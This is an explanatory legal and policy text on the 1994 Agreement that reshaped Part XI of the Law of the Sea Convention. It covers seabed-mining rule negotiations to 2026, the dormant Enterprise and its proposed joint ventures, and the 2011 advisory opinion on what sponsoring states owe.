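Governments could not use the Convention's own procedures to amend Part XI, because those procedures were designed for a treaty already in force and industrial states were unwilling to ratify first and hope for changes later. In April 1993 the negotiators considered four routes: a protocol amending the Convention, an agreement on how to interpret it, an interim regime followed by a conference, and an additional agreement to cover the transition. They concluded that the result had to be legally binding, that two regimes must not exist side by side, and that tacit consent might protect the position of states that had already ratified.

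They called the outcome an agreement on "implementation", although it states repeatedly that articles of the Convention "shall not apply". Four of its own articles make the override work:

- Article 2 requires the parties to read the Agreement and Part XI as a single instrument, in which the Agreement prevails if the two conflict.
- Under Article 4, a state that ratifies the Convention after the adoption of the Agreement consents to both, and no state can join the Agreement alone.
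- Article 5 let a state that had already ratified the Convention choose a simplified procedure when it signed. It then became bound 12 months after the adoption unless it objected in writing.
- Article 7 applied the Agreement provisionally from 16 November 1994 to every state that had consented to its adoption in the General Assembly, unless the state opted out.

Under the last two articles, a state that did not object counted as consenting. Dozens of governments therefore did not have to ratify a second time, and the original Part XI never operated by itself. The Agreement formally came into force on 28 July 1996, after 40 states had accepted it, including at least five developed states with a stake in seabed mining.

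A treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it, so this method left some members unbound by the Agreement. In July 2026, 155 of the Authority's 172 members were parties to it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the Authority's meetings, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The other 17 have accepted only the Convention, and in theory one of them could still insist on the 1982 terms. In practice, all members share one Authority and one Council, and the Assembly filled the Council's vacant seats by acclamation in July 2026, using the 1994 groups.

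### The two-year rule and the missing mining rules

The Council adopts mining rules by consensus, so any of its 36 members can hold them up. Companies feared that opponents would use this power to block mining permanently. Section 1, paragraph 15 of the Agreement guards against this. A state whose company intends to apply for an exploitation contract can ask the Council to finish the rules, and the Council then has two years. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan of work. It judges the plan by the Convention, the Agreement's principles and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

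Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used the rule in the summer of 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules in place. Governments disagreed about what would happen if an application arrived. One reading was that "shall" obliges the Council to approve it, and another was that the Council could not really "consider" a plan it had no power to refuse. The text also does not specify what a provisional approval would allow a company to do. The voting rule makes the dispute more serious, because once the Commission has recommended a plan, two investor states could be enough to block its rejection.

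The Council declared in 2023 that no one should mine commercially without rules, and aimed to finish them in 2025. By July 2026 no company had applied to the Authority for an exploitation contract, so the Council had not had to decide on one, and missing the deadline had no immediate legal consequence.

The Council completed a second reading of the draft in July 2025, but IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* (2025) reported that large parts were still in brackets, which usually mark disagreement. A year later the Council was working on a third version. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates made progress in July 2026 on test mining, regional environmental plans and what counts as state control of a company. They remained divided over liability for damage, the rights of coastal states, the financial terms and how to price environmental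 harm. The news agency PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) added that the Commission had found large gaps in the scientific data needed to set environmental limits.

At the end of the session, the Council asked the secretariat to circulate a draft roadmap by 31 October 2026 and arranged to meet for more talks in March and July 2027.

Nauru complained to the Assembly that it had invoked the rule five years earlier to speed things up and still had no firm deadline. Japan was also worried about the delay, while Greece replied that the work was not a race. By the end of the session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, including France and Germany, which both won Council seats for the term from 2027. The delay already affects exploration. The Commission's chair reported that many contractors were spending far less than planned and were blaming the lack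 of mining rules.

### A rescue or a retreat

In 1994 most governments described the Agreement as a rescue. In the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Australia's delegate said it would create the conditions for universal participation. Malaysia's delegate said that the Convention had only about 60 parties, nearly all developing countries. The Convention also covers navigation, fishing zones and pollution, and Italy's delegate thought a single law for all the oceans was well worth the concessions on mining. The ratifications that followed support this view. Germany joined in October 1994, Italy in 1995, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and the United Kingdom in 1997.

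Iran supported the Agreement but criticised it in the same speech. Its delegate argued that an Enterprise able to compete with other miners was the main way to put the common heritage into effect. He could hardly imagine it becoming competitive without the guaranteed funding and the reserved share of nickel production. He also objected that companies could now explore for about two more decades, which left the benefits to everyone else uncertain. Namibia accepted joint ventures but warned that the Enterprise would fail without favourable conditions.

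Iran's objection holds for the Enterprise, the international operator. But most of what developing states gave up in 1994 were claims on countries that had refused to join the Convention. Sixty mostly poor parties could not have financed a deep-sea mine, and a duty to share technology meant little if the companies that owned it operated under the laws of countries outside the Convention. Developing states also kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved areas, the sharing of revenue and a chamber of their own. The argument that the Agreement rescued the Convention is therefore stronger for the Convention as a whole than for the Enterprise.

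The exchange was nevertheless uneven. Developing states made their concessions at once, while the industrial states only had to say they would probably ratify. Before the vote, Mexico's delegate said that the changes did not guarantee ratification and that Mexico would not sign until ratification looked more likely.

American critics thought the Agreement still conceded too much. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* collects their arguments. Some fear that the Authority could make cooperation on technology compulsory again by making it a condition of contracts. Others expect production limits to return through Article 150, which still calls for protecting developing countries that export minerals. New limits seem unlikely, because the Agreement removed the mechanism for setting them and requires equal treatment of minerals from land and sea.

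As critics say, the United States would have no general veto in the Council, since it would usually need two allies in its chamber to block a decision. But under Article 161 of the Convention, when it is unclear which majority a question requires, the higher one applies, and the Agreement did not change that rule. Critics therefore go too far in suggesting that a bare majority could decide an important question by calling it procedural.

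Supporters of ratification argue in UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* that the Agreement overcame all of Reagan's objections to the mining provisions. This is largely true of the objections he listed in July 1982. Some also claim that the United States could now ratify the Convention without Part XI. They are wrong, because Article 4 of the Agreement commits every new party to both.

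The mining rules may never have been the only obstacle to US membership. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, in which he recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The Clinton administration signed the Agreement in July 1994, and the United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998, but the full Senate has never voted on the Convention. The Agreement reserves a Council seat for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force. That country was the United States, which can have the seat if it joins and wants it. The Assembly elected Italy to the Council in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up its place if the United States became a member.

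## The Enterprise since 1994: an international operator that has never operated

Thirty-two years after the Convention came into force, the Enterprise has no board, no contract and no income. The 1994 Agreement left its functions with the Authority's secretariat until the Council decides that the Enterprise should work independently. Since then a Canadian mining company, the Polish government and a maker of seabed robots have each proposed a joint venture that might have led to that decision. None led to a formal application.

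### Two triggers and an undefined test

The Council must take up the question of the Enterprise's independence when someone applies for a joint venture with the Enterprise, or when the Council approves a plan to mine from anyone other than the Enterprise. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Considerations relating to a proposal by Nautilus Minerals Inc* (2013), a report by the Secretary-General, a joint venture that only explored would be enough to require this, and in theory so would one that only marketed metals.

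The Council can discuss whether the Enterprise should become independent without deciding the question, unless joint ventures with the Enterprise "accord with sound commercial principles". In that case, the Council must issue a directive that makes the Enterprise independent. The Assembly would then elect a Governing Board of 15 and a Director-General to take over from the secretariat.

The Agreement does not specify whether the commercial test applies to joint ventures in general or to a particular proposal. This matters most when the trigger is another company's mining plan, since there may then be no joint venture to assess. It is also unclear whether the directive would approve a specific deal or only launch the Enterprise and leave the deal to its new Board. The Secretary-General preferred to leave the deal to the Board, so that the Enterprise would make its own commercial decisions.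 A partner would then have to negotiate with whoever was standing in for the Enterprise, then submit the result to a Board that had taken no part in the talks and could reject it.

No treaty or regulation defines "sound commercial principles". *Issues relating to the operation of the Enterprise* (International Seabed Authority, 2019) lists five considerations suggested by the Authority's consultants. They are the common heritage principle, freedom from political influence, enough revenue to cover running costs without subsidies from members, gradual growth, and commercial viability, which includes sound management, funds, technology and a market for the metals.

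This makes the test stricter than the phrase suggests. The common heritage principle is not a commercial criterion, so a profitable venture could fail the test on that ground. The consideration about subsidies also goes further than the Agreement, which frees members from any duty to fund the Enterprise but does not forbid it. Nobody can show that a seabed mine would cover its costs until the Authority decides what miners will pay.

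### Nautilus Minerals, 2012–2013

In October 2012, Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise to develop eight blocks of reserved seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which contractors from Belgium, Britain, Russia and China had contributed. The International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013) sets out the terms. Nautilus would spend about $550,000 over three years on a resource estimate, a financial model and a full business proposal. It would also pay the Authority $100,000 a year. The Council would consider the proposal in 2015, and the parties would sign a binding agreement in 2016.

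The contractors that had contributed the blocks had the right of first refusal on any joint venture there, so one of them could have taken over the deal after Nautilus had done the work. The draft terms guarded against this by requiring that Nautilus be repaid three times its costs, or about $1.65 million by its own estimates.

In February 2013 two entities sponsored by Singapore and Fiji gave notice that they would apply for two of the reserved areas in the proposal. Under the nodule rules, the Enterprise had six months to decide whether it wanted those areas. It could get more time, but only a year, by reporting that it was discussing a joint venture. That year would have run out in 2014, before Nautilus had to deliver its full proposal.

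In July 2013 the Council concluded that it was "premature for the Enterprise to function independently", the International Seabed Authority reported, and that Nautilus's proposal should no longer hold up applications from developing countries. Nautilus had so far asked only for permission to negotiate, and independence would have come up two years later. The Council in effect turned down a company that was offering to pay for the groundwork, and asked the Secretary-General for a study instead. The Legal and Technical Commission approved the study's terms of reference in 2018, and the consultants finished it in 2019.

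### Poland, 2018–2021

Poland's environment ministry wrote to the Authority in April 2018 to propose talks on a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Secretary-General appointed Eden Charles, from Trinidad and Tobago, as his special representative for the Enterprise. *Letter dated 17 December 2018 from the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (Charles, 2019) describes two days of negotiations in New York that December. They produced a draft with a 15-year work programme, but several paragraphs were not yet agreed and the business plan was still to come. Poland was still considering the laws it would need to control pollution from seabed mining and to recognise the Enterprise as a legal entity on its territory. Both sides agreed that the venture had to follow sound commercial principles, but neither was sure what those principles were.

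Poland's chief geologist told the Council the following February that his country wanted one reserved area for crusts and probably one for nodules (Jędrysek 2019, *Statement by Professor Mariusz Orion Jędrysek*). According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the draft raised questions about benefit-sharing, transparency, liability and environmental protection.

There was no second round. When Charles asked about one in October 2019, Polish officials replied that they were still consulting internally. He asked again in January, February and April 2020 but learned nothing more, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2020). The Authority's *Report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2021) records another letter that August. Neither report gives a reason for Poland's silence. Poland did not need the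 Enterprise to explore, since it already had a sulphide contract and a share in Interoceanmetal, the joint organisation that had registered as a pioneer investor.

### New talks since 2024

The 1994 Agreement requires the Secretary-General to appoint an interim Director General for the Enterprise from the secretariat's staff. The last holder retired in February 2013, and the post stayed empty for almost 11 years. The Council created a separate position in March 2023, and Charles took it up in January 2024 after international recruitment.

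He met eight sponsoring states and some contractors in July 2024, and wrote to contractors and sponsors in January 2025. Many replied that they could imagine a future joint venture, but some were concerned about the lack of mining rules, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2025). Impossible Metals, which is developing robots to collect nodules, sent a statement of interest in a joint venture on 28 January 2025.

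In September 2025 its affiliate Impossible Metals Bahrain applied to explore reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone without the Enterprise. The rules allow this if a developing state sponsors the company and the Enterprise does not want the site. The Enterprise had six months to decide, but Charles replied within a day that he had no objection. The application was still before the Legal and Technical Commission in May 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026).

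The Enterprise's bargaining position is weak because reserved areas are the main thing it can offer a partner, and a company with the right sponsor can get one without giving the Enterprise a share.

Charles reported in May 2026 that he was having very encouraging discussions with an unnamed entity about transporting, processing and selling minerals as well as exploring for and mining them. He also said he was still talking to a private contractor, possibly the same entity, that he had met at a conference in Florida in November 2025. He had shown contractors a draft joint venture agreement, but only for discussion, because any formal text needs the Council's approval. Some potential partners still cited the lack of mining rules as an obstacle.

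### The Enterprise in 2026

In May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of Charles and one research assistant. It was part of the secretariat, which handled some of its administrative work. The two followed metal markets, attended industry meetings and commented on the draft mining rules. They had also begun to draft the internal rules an independent Enterprise would need. Charles wanted a management structure in place before a trigger event, so that the Enterprise would not have to build one in a hurry.

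In the joint ventures he was discussing, the partner would provide the capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff in the skills they lacked. The Enterprise would provide reserved areas. In March 2024 it had 839,218 square kilometres of these for nodules and 3,000 for crusts, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Draft Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2024). The nodule areas are enough for 11 sites of the size that a pioneer investor could keep under Resolution II. Companies' applications outside the treaty now overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed.

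The Enterprise cannot earn money from mining until it is independent. Members may contribute money voluntarily, but by May 2025 Charles had held only initial discussions about this with a few of them. *Beyond the Mining Code* (Hong, 2026) reports that delegates at the Council's July 2026 meeting discussed the Enterprise's legal status, its possible role and the practical arrangements it would need.

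### A share in the mine instead of a site

Nodule applicants must contribute a reserved area. Applicants for sulphides and crusts can instead offer the Enterprise a share in a future mine. The Authority introduced this option because these deposits are hard to divide into equal halves. *Equity Interest Scheme's Compatibility with the UNCLOS 1982's Common Heritage of Mankind* (Merdekawati and Triatmodjo, 2022) reports that the Authority also considered a form of taxation on contractors, but rejected it because taxing them would have required inspecting their books.

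The contractor makes its choice when it applies to explore, but the share takes effect only when it has a mining contract. The Enterprise then receives at least 20 per cent of the joint venture. Half of this is free and earns profits from the start, while the other half earns nothing until the contractor has recovered its investment. The Enterprise may buy more, up to 50 per cent in total, on the same terms as the contractor. It does not have to provide funds or guarantee debts, and the contractor cannot shrink the 20 per cent by issuing new shares.

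Suppose a contractor invests $900 million and the mine distributes $100 million a year in profits. At first the Enterprise would receive $10 million a year and the contractor $90 million. After ten years the contractor would have its money back, and the Enterprise's income would rise to $20 million a year.

By 2021, 11 of the 12 contractors for these minerals had chosen to offer a share. Only the Russian government had contributed a reserved area for crusts. Poland's plan for a crust venture therefore depended on a site where Russia had the right of first refusal.

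The 11 offers are weak evidence that contractors want the Enterprise as a partner. An offer costs a contractor nothing until mining starts, which may take decades or never happen. The Enterprise has no ships or engineers, so a share in someone else's mine is probably more useful to it than a site of its own. Developing states have more to lose, because each offer leaves them with one fewer reserved area to apply for.

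Merdekawati and Triatmodjo accept that the option contradicts Annex III of the Convention, but argue that states have made it lawful by approving it. In 2013 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to consider the same option for nodules, and the Commission postponed the matter. Merdekawati and Triatmodjo expect that if the Council adopted it, hardly anyone would contribute a reserved area again.

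It is also unclear whether offering a share counts as applying for a joint venture, a point the Secretary-General left open in 2013. If it does, each of the 11 offers should have led the Council to consider the Enterprise's independence.

### Regulating and mining

If the Enterprise ever mines, the Authority will have a mining arm while also writing the rules, awarding the contracts and enforcing them. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a 2026 analysis from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, suggests that the Authority has no way of keeping such functions apart, which leaves it open to capture by interest groups.

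Small examples of the problem already exist. In the negotiations on the mining rules, Charles has argued that a proposed charge to even out contractors' tax burdens should not apply to the Enterprise in the same way. Contractors also comment on the rules, but unlike the Enterprise they are not part of the Authority. In March 2025 the Enterprise and Impossible Metals held a joint event alongside a Council meeting, on artificial intelligence in nodule-collecting robots. The company had proposed a joint venture seven weeks before the event, and its affiliate applied to the Authority for a site six months after it.

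In the Los Angeles Times' *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022), a lawyer for the Authority denied that there was any conflict of interest. The lawyer argued that every regulator has to balance competing interests and that the Enterprise would be an autonomous body with its own elected Board and Director-General. Until it became one, the lawyer said, the secretariat would do little more for it than prepare studies, which created no actual or potential conflict.

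In 2013 the Authority's own Secretary-General objected to the secretariat negotiating with Nautilus on the Enterprise's behalf. The interim Director General was on his staff and answered to him, and the secretariat also had responsibilities to existing contractors and to Nautilus itself. He proposed either a separate unit inside the secretariat or an outside negotiator who would report to the Council. He also recommended that neither should cost the members anything and pointed to the annual fee Nautilus had offered, which would have meant the company was paying the people negotiating against it.

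The Authority has since tried versions of both. Charles began as an outside negotiator under contract, and since 2024 he has held a separate post and reported to the Council and the Assembly himself. This gives him some distance from the Secretary-General, but his two-person office is not very independent of the secretariat, which it relies on for administration.

An independent Enterprise would have its own management and have to sign a contract with the Authority, as other miners do. But the Council would still give the Enterprise directives while approving both its plan of work and those of its competitors. The lawyer's comparison with other regulators does not answer this objection, because balancing the interests of several companies is different from controlling one of them. For now the conflict is mostly about who negotiates for whom, but it would be much more serious once the Enterprise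 had a mine.

### Why the Enterprise has stayed dormant

The simplest explanation for why the Enterprise has never operated is that no one has mined the Area commercially, not even contractors with government budgets. U4 attributes this to uncertain rules, technical and economic barriers and, more recently, environmental risks. A well-funded Enterprise would have faced the same problems. If the 1982 terms had survived, governments might have financed a mine that could not cover its costs.

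In its notice of the Nautilus proposal, the International Seabed Authority said the secretariat would carry out the Enterprise's functions until seabed mining became "a commercial reality". The Agreement does not require the Enterprise to wait that long, since a joint venture for exploration is enough to trigger a decision. Contractors have explored for decades without a mining industry, so the lack of one cannot fully explain why the Enterprise has not explored.

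Lack of capital does not fully explain the difference either. Nauru has far less money than most members of the Authority, but it sponsors an exploration contractor because a private company pays. Nautilus offered to pay the Enterprise's early costs in much the same way.

The 1994 terms did more damage. They removed the Enterprise's guaranteed funding and its claim on contractors' technology, and left it needing partners but with hardly any staff to look for them. Yet the Council was still free to let Nautilus negotiate, and the Enterprise could still borrow or accept gifts from anyone willing to provide the money.

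Member states' lack of interest explains much of the rest. They waited six years for a study and left a compulsory post empty for almost 11 years. In 2017 the Assembly decided it was not the right time to fill the post. African and Latin American states have repeatedly called for an early start, but the Authority's reports record no contributions from them towards one. They may be reluctant partly because governments have little reason to pay for a mining company when there is no seabed mining industry.

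The likeliest account combines these causes. Without an industry, the Enterprise could not have sold metal at a profit. It could have explored, and it did not because few governments wanted to pay for it and the 1994 terms no longer obliged them to. Future events could show which cause matters most:

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The 1994 terms | Other companies mine at a profit, but the Enterprise cannot find a partner even with the Council's support |
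| Lack of capital | A loan or voluntary contributions are enough for the Enterprise to start exploring before anyone mines |
| No commercial mining | Partners apply soon after the Council adopts mining rules and a first mine makes money |
| States' lack of interest | The Council postpones independence even when a partner offers a fully financed joint venture |

The Nautilus proposal is the closest thing to a test so far. The Council's answer suggests a lack of interest, although competing applications from Singapore and Fiji gave it another reason to refuse. Approval of the first commercial mining plan would be a better test, because the Council would then have to consider the Enterprise's independence even if nobody had offered the Enterprise a joint venture.

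## What sponsoring states owe: the 2011 advisory opinion

Because the Enterprise has never operated, only states and the bodies they sponsor have explored the Area under contract. A government that sponsors a company is responsible for seeing that the company follows the rules. The Convention does not make clear how hard the government must try, or what it owes if the company causes damage anyway. The Seabed Disputes Chamber addressed both points in an advisory opinion on 1 February 2011. The opinion was unanimous and was the Chamber's first decision, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) press release *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011).

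### Nauru's request

In April 2008 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. applied to explore reserved areas, with Nauru and Tonga as their sponsors. A year later the two companies asked the Authority to postpone its decision.

Nauru's *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010) explains that Nauru needed a private company to do the mining and had agreed to sponsor one on the assumption that it could limit its own exposure. The government worried that a country sponsoring a mine in the Area could face a claim far beyond its means and lose "more than it actually has", whereas a country that allows a mine on its land mostly risks what it already has, such as its natural environment.

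Nauru first hoped to avoid liability through a contract. Its talks with the Authority raised the idea that a sponsor might do this by signing an agreement that let it inspect the company's work and required the company to follow the Authority's rules. Members of the Legal and Technical Commission then turned out to disagree about what the Convention required of sponsors, and Nauru wanted an answer before it went ahead.

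The Council's members were also divided over whether to ask the Chamber. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Nauru proposal gets seabed council attention*, Nauru's delegate argued that an opinion could identify safeguards missing from its agreement and would show investors that a working tribunal existed. On 6 May 2010 the Council declined to use Nauru's long list of detailed questions. Without a vote, it put three shorter ones to the Chamber:

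1. What are the legal duties of states that sponsor mining in the Area?
2. How far is a state liable if a company it sponsors breaks the rules?
3. What measures must a sponsoring state take to fulfil its responsibility?

ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered these questions in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). Twelve states sent written statements and nine spoke at the hearing. The Chamber turned down a request by Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature to take part as friends of the court.

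### What sponsorship is for

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so it does not by itself bind a mining company, which exists under national law. Sponsorship extends the treaty's obligations to the company, as the Chamber explained in paragraph 75. The Authority binds the company through its regulations and the contract, and the sponsor binds it through national law. States choose whether to sponsor a company (paragraph 78). States that explore on their own account need no sponsor, because the Convention already binds them. The Enterprise has no sponsor either, so the duties below would not make any national government responsible for supervising it.

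The duties cover "activities in the Area", a phrase the Chamber defined because the Convention and the Authority's regulations used it inconsistently. Under paragraphs 94 to 96, the phrase includes collecting minerals, lifting them to the surface, removing water from them, and separating out waste and dumping it at sea. It excludes carrying the minerals to port and extracting the metal on land. The Chamber noted that leaving out water removal and dumping would have exempted some of the most hazardous parts of the work.

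### Due diligence

The Convention makes sponsors responsible for "ensuring" that contractors comply. Nauru had objected that the word normally means to guarantee, and that no government can guarantee the behaviour of a separate company and all its subcontractors. The Chamber largely met this objection by holding, in paragraph 110, that a sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts" and "do the utmost" to obtain compliance, but does not have to achieve it in every case. Lawyers call this an obligation of due diligence, or an obligation of conduct rather than result. The Chamber found support in the French and Spanish texts of the Convention, whose verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, are closer to "see to" or "watch over".

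Suppose the rules limit how much sediment a collector vehicle may stir up, and a contractor exceeds the limit. Under an obligation of result, the sponsor would automatically be in breach. Under due diligence, a court would ask whether the sponsor's law made the limit enforceable, whether anyone checked the company's data, and how officials reacted to warnings.

Paragraph 112 explains this middle position. It would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a private company. But international law does not normally attribute private conduct to states, and relying on that rule alone would make sponsorship almost meaningless.

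The duty requires a government to enforce its laws as well as pass them. The Chamber relied on *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 judgment of the International Court of Justice in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over paper mills on a shared river. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor both public and private operators.

The standard also changes with circumstances. According to paragraph 117, it must be stricter for riskier activities. Exploration is generally riskier than prospecting, and exploitation riskier than exploration, so a sponsor that properly supervises a company's survey ship may have to do much more when that company starts mining. Different minerals may also call for different levels of care, and new scientific or technical knowledge can make existing precautions inadequate.

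This flexibility makes sense for an industry that barely exists, but Nauru had asked for a way to avoid liability "with a high degree of certainty". A standard that changes over time cannot provide that, since a government may only learn after an accident whether a court thinks it did enough.

### Duties of the sponsor's own

Sponsors also have what the Chamber called direct obligations. A state can breach one of these even if its contractor has done nothing wrong.

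| Direct obligation | What the sponsor must do | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Help the Authority control mining by taking all measures necessary for compliance | 124 |
| Precaution | Act on plausible signs of risk even if the scientific evidence is incomplete | 125–135 |
| Best environmental practices | Apply them to nodules as well as sulphides, although only the sulphide rules mentioned them | 136–137 |
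| Emergency guarantees | If a contractor has not guaranteed that it can carry out emergency orders, make it do so or see that the Authority gets help | 138 |
| Compensation | Make sure that people harmed by pollution can seek prompt and adequate compensation under national law | 139–140 |
| Impact assessment | See that the contractor assesses environmental effects, and cooperate with the Authority in monitoring them | 141–150 |

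A state that fulfils its direct obligations also does much of what due diligence requires to secure its contractor's compliance. The distinction between the two kinds of obligation matters mainly when someone claims damages. A state that took all necessary and appropriate measures has a complete defence if its contractor broke the rules, but under paragraph 207 that defence does not cover breaches of the state's own direct obligations.

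The Chamber was most inventive on precaution. Under the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Authority's exploration rules had made this a binding duty for sponsors. The Chamber went further in paragraph 131 by treating precaution as part of due diligence, so that it applies even where no regulation mentions it. In paragraph 135 it also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states in general, but it did not find that the trend was complete.

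The Chamber was more definite about environmental impact assessment, which it considered a general obligation under customary law. *Pulp Mills* had applied this obligation to harm across a border. In paragraph 148 the Chamber reasoned that it may also apply to harm in places that belong to no state, and that "shared resources" could include the common heritage of mankind.

### No lower standard for developing states

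Nauru had asked whether developing countries could meet a lower standard than rich ones. The Chamber concluded in paragraph 158 that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to all sponsors. The Convention's repeated calls for attention to developing countries' interests and needs seem to support a lower standard, but Articles 140 and 148 promote those interests "as specifically provided for" in Part XI. The Chamber found specific provisions on reserved areas, training and technology, and none that lightened a developing state's duties as a sponsor.

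In paragraph 159, the Chamber added a practical concern that if poorer countries had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there and obtain sponsorship in the hope of weaker controls. It warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that echoes the flags of convenience shipowners use when they register vessels in countries with lax rules. Sponsors would then have a reason to compete for companies by demanding less of them, and protection of the seabed would fall to the level offered by the weakest sponsor.

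The one exception is the duty of precaution. Under the Rio Declaration, states should apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so this duty may be stricter for developed states. How strict it is depends on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability, not simply on whether it is a developing country. The exception does not extend to best environmental practices. In paragraph 163 the Chamber added that developing states should receive the help they need, including training, to take part on an equal footing.

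States with the same duties are not equally able to carry them out. In 2010 Nauru said that developing countries were unlikely to have the skills to judge, for example, whether a mining operation would cause serious pollution. Under its draft agreement, the company would have given the state financial and technical help and, if necessary, hired independent officers to monitor the work on the state's behalf. A sponsor that depends on such help may find it hard to be strict with the company that provides it. The Chamber's opinion removes the legal advantage of choosing a weak sponsor, but a company could still prefer a country with good laws and few inspectors. How far this applies to existing contractors depends on who controls them.

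### When a sponsor has to pay

The contractor is liable for its own wrongful acts, and the sponsor only for its own failures. For the sponsor to owe compensation under the Convention, three conditions must hold:

- the state failed to carry out one of its duties;
- damage occurred;
- the state's failure caused the damage, which the claimant has to prove, because under paragraph 182 a court cannot presume it.

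The Convention is more lenient than general international law because it requires damage for liability. Under general international law, a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if nobody suffers a material loss. The Chamber noted in paragraph 210 that the general rules still apply to a sponsor that neglects its duties without causing damage.

Some participants wanted sponsoring states to be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. The Chamber rejected this in paragraph 189 because it would contradict the idea of due diligence. Others argued for residual liability, under which the state would pay whatever the contractor could not. Governments disagreed about this in their statements, and in paragraph 204 the Chamber concluded that the Convention does not allow it.

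The contractor and its sponsor are also not jointly and severally liable, an arrangement that would let a claimant recover the full sum from either of them. Two states that sponsor the same company normally are jointly and severally liable, so if both failed in their duties and caused damage, the claimant could pursue the richer one for the full sum.

A sponsor that is liable owes the actual amount of the damage, with no upper limit. ITLOS points out in paragraph 194 that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution instead combine strict liability with a cap. Nauru had asked whether a court would take a developing state's finances into account, and the Chamber allowed no such reduction. A small country therefore owes nothing if it was diligent, but could face the kind of bill Nauru feared if it was negligent.

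The Convention does not specify who may claim compensation or which kinds of damage count. In paragraphs 179 and 180 the Chamber suggested that the Authority, other contractors, other users of the sea and coastal states might all have claims. It also thought compensation could cover harm to the Area and the marine environment themselves. It based the Authority's right to claim on its role of acting for mankind. It suggested that any party to the Convention might also be able to claim, because the duty to protect the environment in the Area is owed to everyone.

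### A spill by an insolvent contractor

To see how the tests fit together, suppose a company has a contract to mine nodules. Its riser, the pipe that carries the nodules up to the ship, wears beyond the contract's limit and bursts. Sediment and crushed rock ruin part of another contractor's site and cause $500 million of damage. The company goes bankrupt, and its insurance and remaining assets cover $120 million, leaving $380 million for someone else to bear.

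The sponsor's duties apply because the accident happened while the company was lifting nodules. If a cargo ship had sunk while carrying the same nodules to port, Part XI would not have made the sponsor responsible.

In the first case, the sponsor was diligent. It had a mining law with penalties, checked the company's finances and insurance, and sent inspectors regularly. The company hid the worn section from the inspectors and falsified its maintenance records. The state did not fail in its duties, so it owes nothing for the damage. The neighbouring contractor could argue that a diligent state would have required more insurance. That argument might fail, because the Chamber said national law may cover financial viability but set no minimum.

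Now assume that the sponsor only signed the sponsorship certificate. It has no mining law and has never inspected the ship. Its failure is obvious, but the neighbour must still show that this failure caused the damage. The evidence of causation is strong if a routine inspection would have found the worn pipe and a proper law would have let officials stop the work. Under paragraph 202, the state owes nothing where the contractor has covered the damage in full, so here the sponsor would presumably owe the unpaid $380 million. If the pipe burst because of a hidden defect that no inspector could have found, the sponsor's negligence did not cause the damage and it would owe nothing.

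| | Diligent sponsor | Negligent sponsor, causal link proved | Negligent sponsor, no causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the state fail in a duty? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is there damage? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the failure cause it? | No failure | Yes | No |
| Contractor pays | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Sponsor owes | Nothing | $380 million | Nothing |
| Loss left uncovered | $380 million | None, if the sponsor can pay | $380 million |

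A contractor is liable only for wrongful acts. If the pipe failed because of a hidden defect, and the contractor had maintained it correctly and broken no rule, the neighbour might not recover even the $120 million.

The middle column also depends on the sponsor being able to pay $380 million. A tiny state could lose the case and be unable to pay, leaving the neighbour to bear most of the loss again. The Chamber discussed contractors that cannot pay, but not sponsors that cannot.

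### The trust fund

The Chamber recognised that its reading left some losses uncovered, and concluded in paragraph 209 that customary law could not fill the gap. In paragraphs 205 and 209, it suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to compensate for damage that the contractor has not fully paid for and for which the sponsor is not liable. Article 235 of the Convention already mentions compensation funds as a possibility.

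The Authority took up the idea in its draft mining rules as an Environmental Compensation Fund. Under the 2019 draft, the fund would have paid to prevent, limit or repair damage when nobody else could be made to pay, and also for research and training. Wang, Wang and Pan (2025), in *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area*, judged the 2025 draft a significant improvement, with more detailed procedures and a more precise scope.

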